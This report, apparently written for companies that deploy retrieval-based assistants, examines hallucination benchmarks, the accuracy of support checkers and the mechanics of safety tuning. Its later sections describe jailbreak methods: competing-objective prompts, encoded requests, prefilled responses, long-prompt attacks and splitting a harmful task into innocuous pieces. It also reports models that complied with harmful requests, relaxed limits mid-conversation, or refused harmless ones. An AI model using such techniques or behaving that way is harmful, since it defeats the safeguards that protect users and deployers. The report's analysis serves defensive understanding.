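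One version of the instruction told GPT-4 that it "MUST absolutely strictly adhere" to the document, and another invited it to use reasonable judgment. With the looser wording, GPT-4 followed the document less often, especially when it was confident in its own answer.

This leaves the deployer with a dilemma. A model that always follows the document repeats the document's errors. A model that overrules the document when it seems wrong will catch some errors, but it is then unfaithful by design, and will sometimes overrule a document that was right. The better choice depends on how often the documents are right when the two disagree. Call that share c, and assume that one of the two is always right. A model that always follows the document is right in a share c of the conflicts. GPT-4o, at the rates in the table, followed the correct document 90.3% of the time and kept its own correct answer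 in 32.7% of the cases where the document was wrong, so it is right in a share

0.903c + 0.327(1 − c)

Always following the document does better when c is above about 77%. The threshold is about 86% for Claude 3 Opus, which kept more of its own correct answers. Both figures are only a rough guide because they depend on the kinds of error the researchers planted. For a company's own leave policy, c should be close to 100%, and a strict instruction makes sense as long as someone keeps the files up to date. For medical questions answered from the open web, c may be much lower. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the strict instruction also roughly doubled the damage from outdated documents.

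Wu and colleagues tested a system that produces one answer with the document and one without, then keeps the one in which the model is relatively more confident. On an equal mix of the two kinds of conflict, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of cases in which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method would therefore make an assistant less accurate in a company whose documents are nearly always right.

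### Where closed models stand

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 examples that has been used to test the closed models many companies buy. Each example combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The subjects include finance, law, medicine and retail. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used updated AI judges to score 15 closed models, and also tested how well those models answered factual questions from memory.

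| Model | Grounding score | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The judges fail a whole response if a single claim in it lacks support or if it doesn't properly address the request, so a score of 74.2% does not mean that a quarter of the model's claims are unsupported. A response with 20 independent claims, each with a 98.5% chance of being supported, would pass only about 74% of the time. The rate per claim matters more to an employee who relies on one sentence of a summary, while the rate per response matters more to a lawyer who forwards the whole summary to a client.

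The two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also imperfect. On 320 responses that people had also rated, GPT-5 agreed with the people 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76%. The people accepted about 79% of the responses, while the judges' published precision and recall imply that they accepted about 70% on average, so the scores in the table may be somewhat too low. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted about half of the responses that people had rejected, and GPT-5 accepted about a third. Google built the benchmark and supplied one of the judges, which is a reason for caution about its own models' high ranking, although Cheng and colleagues added a judge from another company to reduce that bias.

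The comparison between columns depends less on how strict the judges were. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than half as many questions from memory as Gemini 3 Pro, yet the two had nearly the same grounding score. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. A deployer that upgrades therefore needs to retest how well the model keeps to the documents.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones are probably better. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report released with the model, describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. But a company can't work out the error rate on its own documents from a model's improvement over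 earlier ones. To measure that rate, it can copy the RIKER design on a small scale by asking the assistant about policies, suppliers and employees that don't exist and counting how often it describes them anyway.

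## What citations and automatic support checks prove

Many assistants show a source next to each statement, so an employee who reads "16 weeks" can open the leave policy and look for the figure. But the cited document may not exist, or it may not support the statement. Anyone can spot a missing document by following the link, but someone has to read the document to check whether it supports the statement.

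A deployer can nearly eliminate citations to documents that don't exist by having ordinary software attach the links and choose them only from the corpus. Every link then leads to a real document, whatever the model writes. This guarantee covers only the link. The model still writes the sentence being cited and can get a detail wrong, such as a number of weeks.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

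*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counted the two failures separately. Its benchmark has 950 questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model adds two follow-up questions to each, so every conversation has three responses. The model under test is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

For every subject except programming, an automatic judge checks up to five claims from each response, for a maximum of 1,500 per model and subject. It searches the web for the cited source, opens the full text (including PDFs) and keeps the 1,500 or so words most relevant to the claim. It then decides whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. These are the results for questions about research papers.

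| Model | Source failed | Claim unsupported | Real source, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. It assumes that the judge counted a claim as unsupported whenever its source failed. The judge's instructions for legal cases include this rule, and Fan and colleagues describe the instructions for research papers as similar.

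Web search removed more than three-quarters of the source failures for both models. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that cited a real source but were not supported by it, but left GPT's share almost unchanged. With search on, about a quarter of Claude's claims that cited a real source were not supported by it, compared with about half of GPT's. A reader who checked only that each source existed would have missed most of the bad claims from either model.

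Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often, which probably explains part of the gap between them. Getting the full text is easier for a company's assistant, because its retriever delivers the text of the leave policy directly.

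The judge is also strict. It fails claims that the source only partly supports, and it once rejected a citation because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. In another case, a model cited a psychology book for the advice to answer a struggling student with guiding questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The human annotators accepted the claim, but the judge failed it because the sample questions were not in the book. Some of the unsupported claims in the table are therefore embellishments like this one, not inventions.

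To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten responses about research papers. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The judge matched their shared verdicts 87.9% of the time on support and 97.0% on whether the source existed. The support percentages are consistent with the judge getting 12 of 99 claims wrong. Those 99 were the clearer cases, since claims on which the students disagreed were left out. For legal cases, a third person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 86% of those on support, though seeing the judge's verdicts first may have made the reviewer more inclined to accept them.

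The judge made mistakes in both directions, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those in the table. But if it is wrong about 12% of the time, its errors can move a rate by at most 12 points. Even with web search, at least 17% of Claude's claims and 39% of GPT's would then still lack support.

Search helped more in some subjects than in others. The next table gives the overall hallucination rate, which counts a claim as hallucinated if it fails either the source check or the support check. For programming, the rate is the share of responses that contain a non-existent package, function or installation command.

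| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

GPT did slightly worse on legal cases with search than without it, as did Claude on programming. A deployer that measures the benefit of search on one kind of question can't assume the same benefit on another.

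Errors also carried over within a conversation. Depending on the model, between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first response reappeared in later ones, and hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in all the subjects that required citations. Each model's context includes its own earlier answers, so an earlier mistake can lead to later ones. An employee who notices a false citation may do better to start a new conversation.

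HalluHard is difficult by design, and search works much better on easier questions. GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, about 3% of which contain errors. HalluHard tested only models from 2025. Newer and larger models did better within the GPT and Claude families, so the models of late 2026 probably have lower hallucination rates.

Reasoning before answering helped some models and not others. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, but cited more sources at higher ones. More citations make an answer look better documented, but they also give the model more chances to attribute a claim to a source that doesn't contain it.

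Fan and colleagues also separately tested models on short questions without citations. Models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that did not exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. A company that tests its assistant only on fictitious suppliers may therefore underestimate how often the assistant invents details about small, real ones.

### Legal research tools sold as avoiding hallucination

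Law firms buy research tools that search a database of cases and statutes and have a model write the answer. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool. LexisNexis promised answers grounded in a "closed universe of authoritative content". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products and GPT-4, a general-purpose model. They write that neither company published evidence for its claims.

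"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested GPT-4 and commercial legal research products on more than 200 legal questions. The measures were fixed in a plan registered before any results were collected, and every answer was reviewed by hand. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave correct information without a citation. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The legal research products did better, but by less than their vendors had advertised.

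| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | about 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | under 25% | about 17% | over 60% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar overall hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of the questions. More than 40% of those complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 20% for Lexis+ AI. A buyer who compares only the overall rates would rank the two products as about equal.

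Magesh and colleagues describe quite different errors. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct a user's false belief about how Justice Ginsburg had voted on same-sex marriage, and added more false information. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Because the *Casey* judgment exists and does contain that test, neither a link to it nor a comparison with its text would reveal that the answer is wrong about current law.

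Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, released in May 2024, because it tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of the Westlaw product the company considered right for such questions. The researchers then got access to the Westlaw product, which hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, showed it was about 90% accurate.

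Both figures could be accurate, since the two sides used different questions. Magesh and colleagues wrote theirs to expose weaknesses, and a typical day's research probably includes fewer such questions. But Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions, so a law firm can't tell how closely they resemble its own. Magesh and colleagues tested the products as they were in 2024, and vendors have since replaced the underlying models and added new tools, so the study's percentages are no longer a good estimate of what a firm would get today. The results are still good evidence that searching an authoritative database does not by itself make the answers accurate.

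### Genuine cases with invented quotations

*United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, involved a later product from the same vendor. John Farris had pleaded guilty, and the trial court increased his sentencing level because it found that he had led others in drug trafficking. He appealed. A member of his lawyer's staff uploaded the court documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI platform for lawyers, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and filed it.

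The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited: the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines and two earlier decisions of the same court, *Washington* and *Anthony*. All three sources were real. The judges looked for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so the lawyer had not just miscited real quotations.

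The brief was also wrong about what the two cases had decided. It cited *Washington* as reversing an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld the increase. The court in *Anthony* did set an increase aside, but only because of how the trial court had counted the participants. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, although he had conceded doing so.

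Confirming that the three sources exist would have caught none of these errors. A simple program, with no AI, could have caught all three faulty quotations by searching each source for the quoted words. A deployer can run this search automatically on every quotation, with the usual adjustments for brackets, omitted words and line breaks. The search would not have revealed that *Washington* was decided the other way, because that requires interpreting the decision.

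The lawyer admitted that he had not adequately checked the draft. He had spent six hours editing it, but he could have improved its wording and structure without reading the cases it cites. The court held him responsible, refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, and courts see only the ones that lawyers miss. The Sixth Circuit warned that lawyers must check citations even when the tool comes from a trusted legal vendor, citing the study by Magesh and colleagues.

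### How an automatic support check works

Few employees will check every answer against the leave policy, so deployers can have software do it. Suppose the policy allows up to 16 weeks of leave after a birth and calls for eight weeks' notice, and the assistant answers, "You can take 16 weeks of fully paid leave if you tell HR eight weeks in advance."

A typical support check splits the answer into separate claims. Here there are three: the leave lasts up to 16 weeks, it is fully paid, and HR needs eight weeks' notice. The check then scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how well the source passages support it. The scorer may be a small model trained on examples of supported and unsupported statements, or a general language model prompted to do the scoring. In this invented example, the scores are 0.96, 0.15 and 0.94. The second is low because the policy does not mention pay.

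The check must then combine the scores and compare the result with a threshold. One strict rule is

pass if min_j max_i S(c_j, d_i) ≥ t

S(c_j, d_i) is the score for claim c_j against passage d_i, and t is the threshold. The formula takes each claim's highest score across the passages, then the lowest of those scores across the claims. With a threshold of 0.6, the answer fails because of the claim about pay. If the check averaged the claims' scores instead, the result would be 0.68 and the answer would pass. Averaging hides single errors, especially in long answers. When an answer fails, the system blocks it, removes the claim, prompts the model to try again or shows a warning, depending on how the deployer has set it up.

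The strict rule can reject correct claims. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a half-time employee that her leave pay will equal eight weeks of full-time pay, combining the length of leave from one passage with the part-time rule from another. No single passage supports that claim, so it fails the check. Comparing the claim with all the passages together avoids this problem but gives the scorer more text to search.

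Splitting an answer into claims is probably easier than checking those claims against the source. In the HalluHard study, the automatic extractor found every claim that the two students had found, plus seven valid ones that at least one of them had missed, and it extracted only one that it should have left out. SAFE, an older checker that reads only search-engine snippets, agreed with the students on 81.8% of the claims, compared with 87.9% for the judge that opened the full text. The difference is only six of the 99 claims, so the exact gap is uncertain, but missing context explained half of the cases in which only the full-text judge was right.

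A company's support check often compares the answer only with the passages the retriever found. If a rule on part-time staff is in a passage that the search missed, the check can't detect that the answer contradicts it.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer support checks to deployers. Amazon's gives each response one score for support and another for relevance to the question, and the deployer sets a threshold for each. Google's returns an overall support score and citations for individual claims. Microsoft's marks the unsupported parts of an answer and can rewrite them to fit the source. All three compare the answer with text that the deployer supplies. They can't establish whether that text is true, so an answer taken from an outdated handbook passes.

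Support checks can also miss omissions. If the policy grants 16 weeks only to people who have worked at the company for a year, the sentence "The policy provides for 16 weeks of leave" may well pass, even though it would mislead someone who has worked there for less than a year. A check on individual claims tests whether the source supports what the answer contains, so it doesn't detect a condition that the answer left out.

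### How accurate the checkers are

A checker's measured accuracy depends heavily on the examples used to test it. *FaithBench* (2024) is a set of summaries by ten models in which people marked the hallucinations. Most of the annotators were experts in hallucination detection, and half had published research on it. The researchers chose summaries on which the leading automatic detectors disagreed. Most detectors were right only about half the time on these summaries, no better than chance.

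That result shows that two reputable checkers can give opposite results on the same answer, and that an accuracy figure from easy examples may not hold for subtle errors. A checker can still be useful on ordinary answers, since the selection left out all the errors that every detector recognised. As models improve, blatant errors become rarer, and subtle ones may make up a larger share of those that remain.

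Rankings of models by hallucination rate have the same problem, because a detector usually counts the hallucinations. Vectara, which sells RAG systems, has published a well-known ranking since 2023. It had each model summarise a set of documents and used its own detection model to count the summaries that departed from them. The company's researchers later described the limits of such detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and introduced a replacement called FaithJudge, a language model that receives examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges a new answer. They report that the examples substantially improve its judgements.

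A deployer could copy the idea by collecting a few dozen wrong answers about its own policies, marking what is wrong with each, and giving them to the checker. It would have to do the marking carefully, because people disagree even when they take care. Most of the disagreements between the two students in the HalluHard study were over whether a source must contain a claim's specific terms or only clearly support the same idea. The deployer has to settle that question before it can measure how often its checker is right.

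Vectara has also replaced its test documents with a larger and more difficult set to keep up with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model's rate on the old set can't be compared with another model's rate on the new one. Neither set includes a given company's internal documents, such as its leave policy.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are unsupported. A checker that catches 80% of unsupported answers flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 supported answers, that adds 95 false flags, so about 70% of its 135 flags are wrong.

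In general, the share of alarms that are real is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of answers that are unsupported, s is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The next table keeps s at 80% and f at 10% and changes only how often the assistant goes wrong.

| Unsupported answers per 1,000 | Missed | Alarms | False alarms | Unsupported among answers that pass |
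|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 107 | 99 (93%) | 0.2% |
| 50 | 10 | 135 | 95 (70%) | 1.2% |
| 200 | 40 | 240 | 80 (33%) | 5.3% |

If a company replaces its model with a more faithful one and keeps the same checker, a larger share of the alarms will be false. Staff will see fewer real problems among almost as many alarms, and they may start to dismiss them all.

The check is still worth having in this example, because it lowers the share of unsupported answers that reach employees from 5% to 1.2%. If a person needs five minutes to compare an answer with its source, reviewing only the 135 flagged answers takes about 11 hours, compared with about 83 hours for all 1,000. Blocking flagged answers without review takes no staff time, but it withholds 95 supported answers to stop 40 unsupported ones. That could be reasonable for questions about drug doses but not for questions about the canteen.

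Real checkers may do worse than the one in the example. In the FACTS study, the AI judge GPT-5 missed about a third of the responses that people had rejected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half. The published agreement rates imply that GPT-5 also wrongly rejected roughly 27% of the responses that people had accepted, and Gemini roughly 17%. If 50 of 1,000 answers were unsupported, GPT-5 would miss about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 250 supported ones, while Gemini would miss about 25 and wrongly flag about 160. The study's responses were often long and based on long documents, so the judges might do better on a short answer about parental leave.

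A deployer can catch more errors by raising the threshold, or by adding a different checker and flagging whatever either one flags, but both methods produce more false alarms. If two checkers each caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of good answers, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96% of errors and wrongly flag 19% of good answers. In practice they would catch less than 96%, because a subtle error missed by one model is more likely to be missed by another. A checker built on the model that wrote the answer is also more likely to miss that model's errors.

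People who review flagged answers can see the false alarms but not the errors the checker missed. A company can estimate the number of missed errors only by having someone check a random sample of the answers that passed, and the sample has to be fairly large. If 1.2% of those answers are unsupported, a sample of 100 has about a 30% chance of containing none of them, which could easily lead the company to conclude that its checker misses nothing. With a sample of 300, that chance falls to about 3%.

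## What safety tuning changes in a model

A check that an answer is supported by its source documents could pass working malware that an assistant had copied accurately from one of them. To prevent dangerous answers, deployers rely largely on safety tuning, which changes the model's parameters.

### How the training works

Training usually starts with people or another model writing good responses to many requests, including refusals of harmful ones. The provider trains the model to imitate these responses. The provider also has annotators compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one, which is easier than writing a perfect response. If the request is for malware, the better response is normally the refusal.

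Many providers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. The usual formula for the chance that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Here x is the request and r is the score, or reward. If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by two points, the chance that the annotator prefers it is 88%. The provider trains a reward model to give scores that fit the annotators' choices. It then has the language model write many responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a reliable reward model is hard to train, and a poor one can make the result much worse.

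*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a tuning method that needs no reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In the paper's tests, the method matched or outperformed existing methods with almost no adjustment of settings. The paper left open how models trained this way would handle inputs unlike the training data.

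Providers also write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training that aims to match the model's behaviour to the values in it. A model can use written principles to compare responses itself, so the provider needs fewer human judgements. The principles affect the finished model's behaviour through this training, rather than by the model looking up its answers in the constitution.

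### Why harmful responses become rare but not impossible

In the standard version of this training, the provider looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses y that π gives to request x, and π_ref is the original model, before this stage of training. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the divergence between the two models, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over π's responses. It is zero if the models are identical and grows as they become more different. The setting β controls the size of the penalty for this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that exploits mistakes in the reward model.

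*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each request that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the best model, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there. The same rearrangement makes direct preference training possible, because Z(x) is the same for two responses to one request and cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Only the probabilities from the two language models remain.

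For any finite reward, exp(r/β) is positive, so training multiplies the original probability of each response by a positive number. Every response that the original model could give therefore still has a probability above zero.

Suppose the original model answers a request for malware with working code 20% of the time and otherwise refuses. If the refusal's reward is 10 points higher and β is 1, the odds of the harmful response fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 11 harmful responses per million. The next table shows the rate of harmful responses for smaller reward gaps and how often annotators would prefer the refusal.

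| Reward gap | Annotators prefer the refusal | Harmful responses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200,000 |
| 2 | 88% | about 33,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 1,700 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 11 |

Real training doesn't reach this idealised optimum exactly, because the provider can train on only a tiny fraction of possible requests and the reward model's scores are estimates. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best result that any training method could achieve with a given reward and original model, but it too assumes an ideal reward model.

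If a deployer sets the temperature to zero and a refusal is by far the most likely response to a request, the model will practically never give the harmful response. But this setting doesn't help if the request is worded differently and the harmful response is the most likely one.

### Competing aims and unfamiliar inputs

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces the success of jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

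Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm. A prompt can add harmless-looking instructions that make a refusal an unlikely continuation. In the formula, this raises the original model's probability of the harmful response. If that probability rises from 20% to 99%, a reward gap of 10 leaves about 4,500 harmful responses per million instead of 11.

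Mismatched generalisation arises because the main training run covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore be able to interpret a request in an unusual encoding even though its training included no examples of refusing one. If safety training has no effect on such requests, the model behaves as in the top row of the table, where the reward gap is zero.

Wei and colleagues tested 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both released in 2023, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They labelled the responses by hand. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. The most effective single attack worked on 94% of the requests for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests that both models had refused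 when asked plainly. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

A control experiment supports the explanation based on competing objectives. GPT-4 complied with 8 of the 32 requests when Wei and colleagues added instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when they reversed those instructions. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not examine the models' parameters or training data. They also counted any on-topic response as a successful attack, even if it was not accurate enough to be useful.

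Claude v1.3 resisted every attack based on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. But other attacks still worked, and it also refused a harmless request when it came with the role-play instructions. Training against one kind of attack can therefore leave a model vulnerable to others and make it refuse harmless requests.

Greater capability also created new weaknesses. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode the encoded requests, while GPT-4 could and sometimes complied. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix the problem by themselves. They also pointed out that GPT-4's training objective penalises divergence from the original model, which creates a trade-off between safety and keeping the original model's behaviour. They suggested building human values into the main training run from the start and using safety mechanisms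 as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the first three tokens of the response. Training can make a harmful response 22,000 times less likely by changing only the first factor. Once a response begins with "I can't help", the rest will almost certainly be a refusal, even if training didn't change the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

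Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training in Gemma and Llama-2, two families of open-weight models, had changed the first few tokens of responses far more than later ones. If someone supplied the opening words of a compliant response to a harmful request, the model tended to continue it.

The training objective doesn't require refusals to be this shallow. Suppose the original model has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking off a harmful response partway through, and that breaking off earns the same reward as refusing at once. If that reward is 10 higher than the reward for finishing the response, the ideal model would break off about 96% of the time. Real models do so less often, probably because their training includes few responses that begin badly and then recover.

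Later methods affect tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference training with a version that presents the training material in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppressed every token in 200 unsafe responses. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with staged training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale with staged training, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary method. The staged models also remained safer when someone else supplied the start of the response.

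A model that has started to comply with a harmful request may still contain a usable signal that its response is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through a response, and examined the model's internal state at that point. The state distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones, and the distinction was clearer the longer the response had run. A system with access to these internal states could use them to stop a harmful response at any point.

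The weakness remained in mid-2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 when someone else wrote the start of its response. A deployer can use ordinary software to stop users from writing that text directly, but users can still ask the model to begin in a particular way.

### A theorem about prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any positive probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely.

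The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Each sentence of the prompt shifts weight towards the part more likely to have produced it. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the badly behaved part are

α/(1 − α) × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where α is that part's starting weight and Lᵢ is how many times more likely it is than the well-behaved part to produce sentence i. Suppose α is 11 in a million and every sentence is three times as likely to come from the badly behaved part. Eleven sentences then bring its weight to about two-thirds. Making α a thousand times smaller would add only six sentences to the prompt needed to pass one half.

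The result doesn't apply if α is zero, for instance because the model never learned the dangerous information, or if the model doesn't behave like such a mixture. Training could make a model more likely to refuse as suspicious text builds up, so that further sentences stop helping the attacker. A limit on prompt length can rule out the prompts whose existence the theorem guarantees. Because the theorem covers only the model, a separate filter could still block the prompt or the response.

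Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it is not safe against hostile prompts. That is a good reason not to treat safety tuning as a guarantee. But their theorem doesn't show how hard such prompts are to find, or how often an ordinary user would write one by accident.

### What later training changed

Providers have since made models much harder to manipulate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. It combines the model's refusals with separate filters and monitoring after the fact.

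Anthropic had the security firm Gray Swan run an automated attacker against Claude Fable 5.1, using 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful information for two of the 200, both from the second group. The attacks in 2023 almost always succeeded, but they used different questions and methods, and Fable 5.1 has filters around it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training.

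A model or filter can also refuse only what it can recognise as harmful. In ten other sessions, testers divided an attack into pieces that looked harmless and never told Fable 5.1 their goal. Six sessions produced no working attack, and in the other four the testers succeeded only with the help of a second, less capable model. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal openly.

### How often current models comply with harmful requests

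Most employees never attempt a jailbreak, so a deployer also needs to know how a model responds to plain requests. Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and on harmless requests about the same sensitive subjects. In the table, "Bare model" means the model as a company's software receives it, without standing instructions, and "Claude.ai" means the model with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat product. Neither set of results includes the effect of the separate filters that Anthropic adds in normal use.

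| Model | Helped with harm, bare model | Helped with harm, Claude.ai | Refused harmless, bare model | Refused harmless, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

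Fable 5.1 helped with about one harmful request in 200 when it had Anthropic's instructions, and about 11 times as often without them. A company that builds its own assistant and writes instructions only about parental leave may therefore get results closer to those without Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic encourages companies to add their own safety instructions.

The failures were often less serious than the word "harm" suggests. Most of the gap between the bare Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly, and it counted many responses that discouraged drug use as failures because they included such details.

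Fable 5.1 also did worse than the older models without instructions, so a newer model is not always safer in this respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes another slight decline from Opus 5, again mainly on illegal drugs. In November the company released the upgrade announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures in the table are now from the previous generation.

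Long conversations remain harder than single requests. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 on its own responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases, give or take 14 points, compared with 94% when it had the Claude.ai instructions. Anthropic's reviewers found that, across several subjects, the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to write as an extremist when the request looked like an academic or historical exercise. These weaknesses resemble the conflict between competing aims that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, though they now appear much less often.

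### How often they refuse harmless requests

Safety tuning can also make a model refuse too often. If training rewards caution much more than helpfulness, the model learns to refuse a question about a lethal dose whether a nurse or a poisoner asks it. Providers try to prevent this by also training the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

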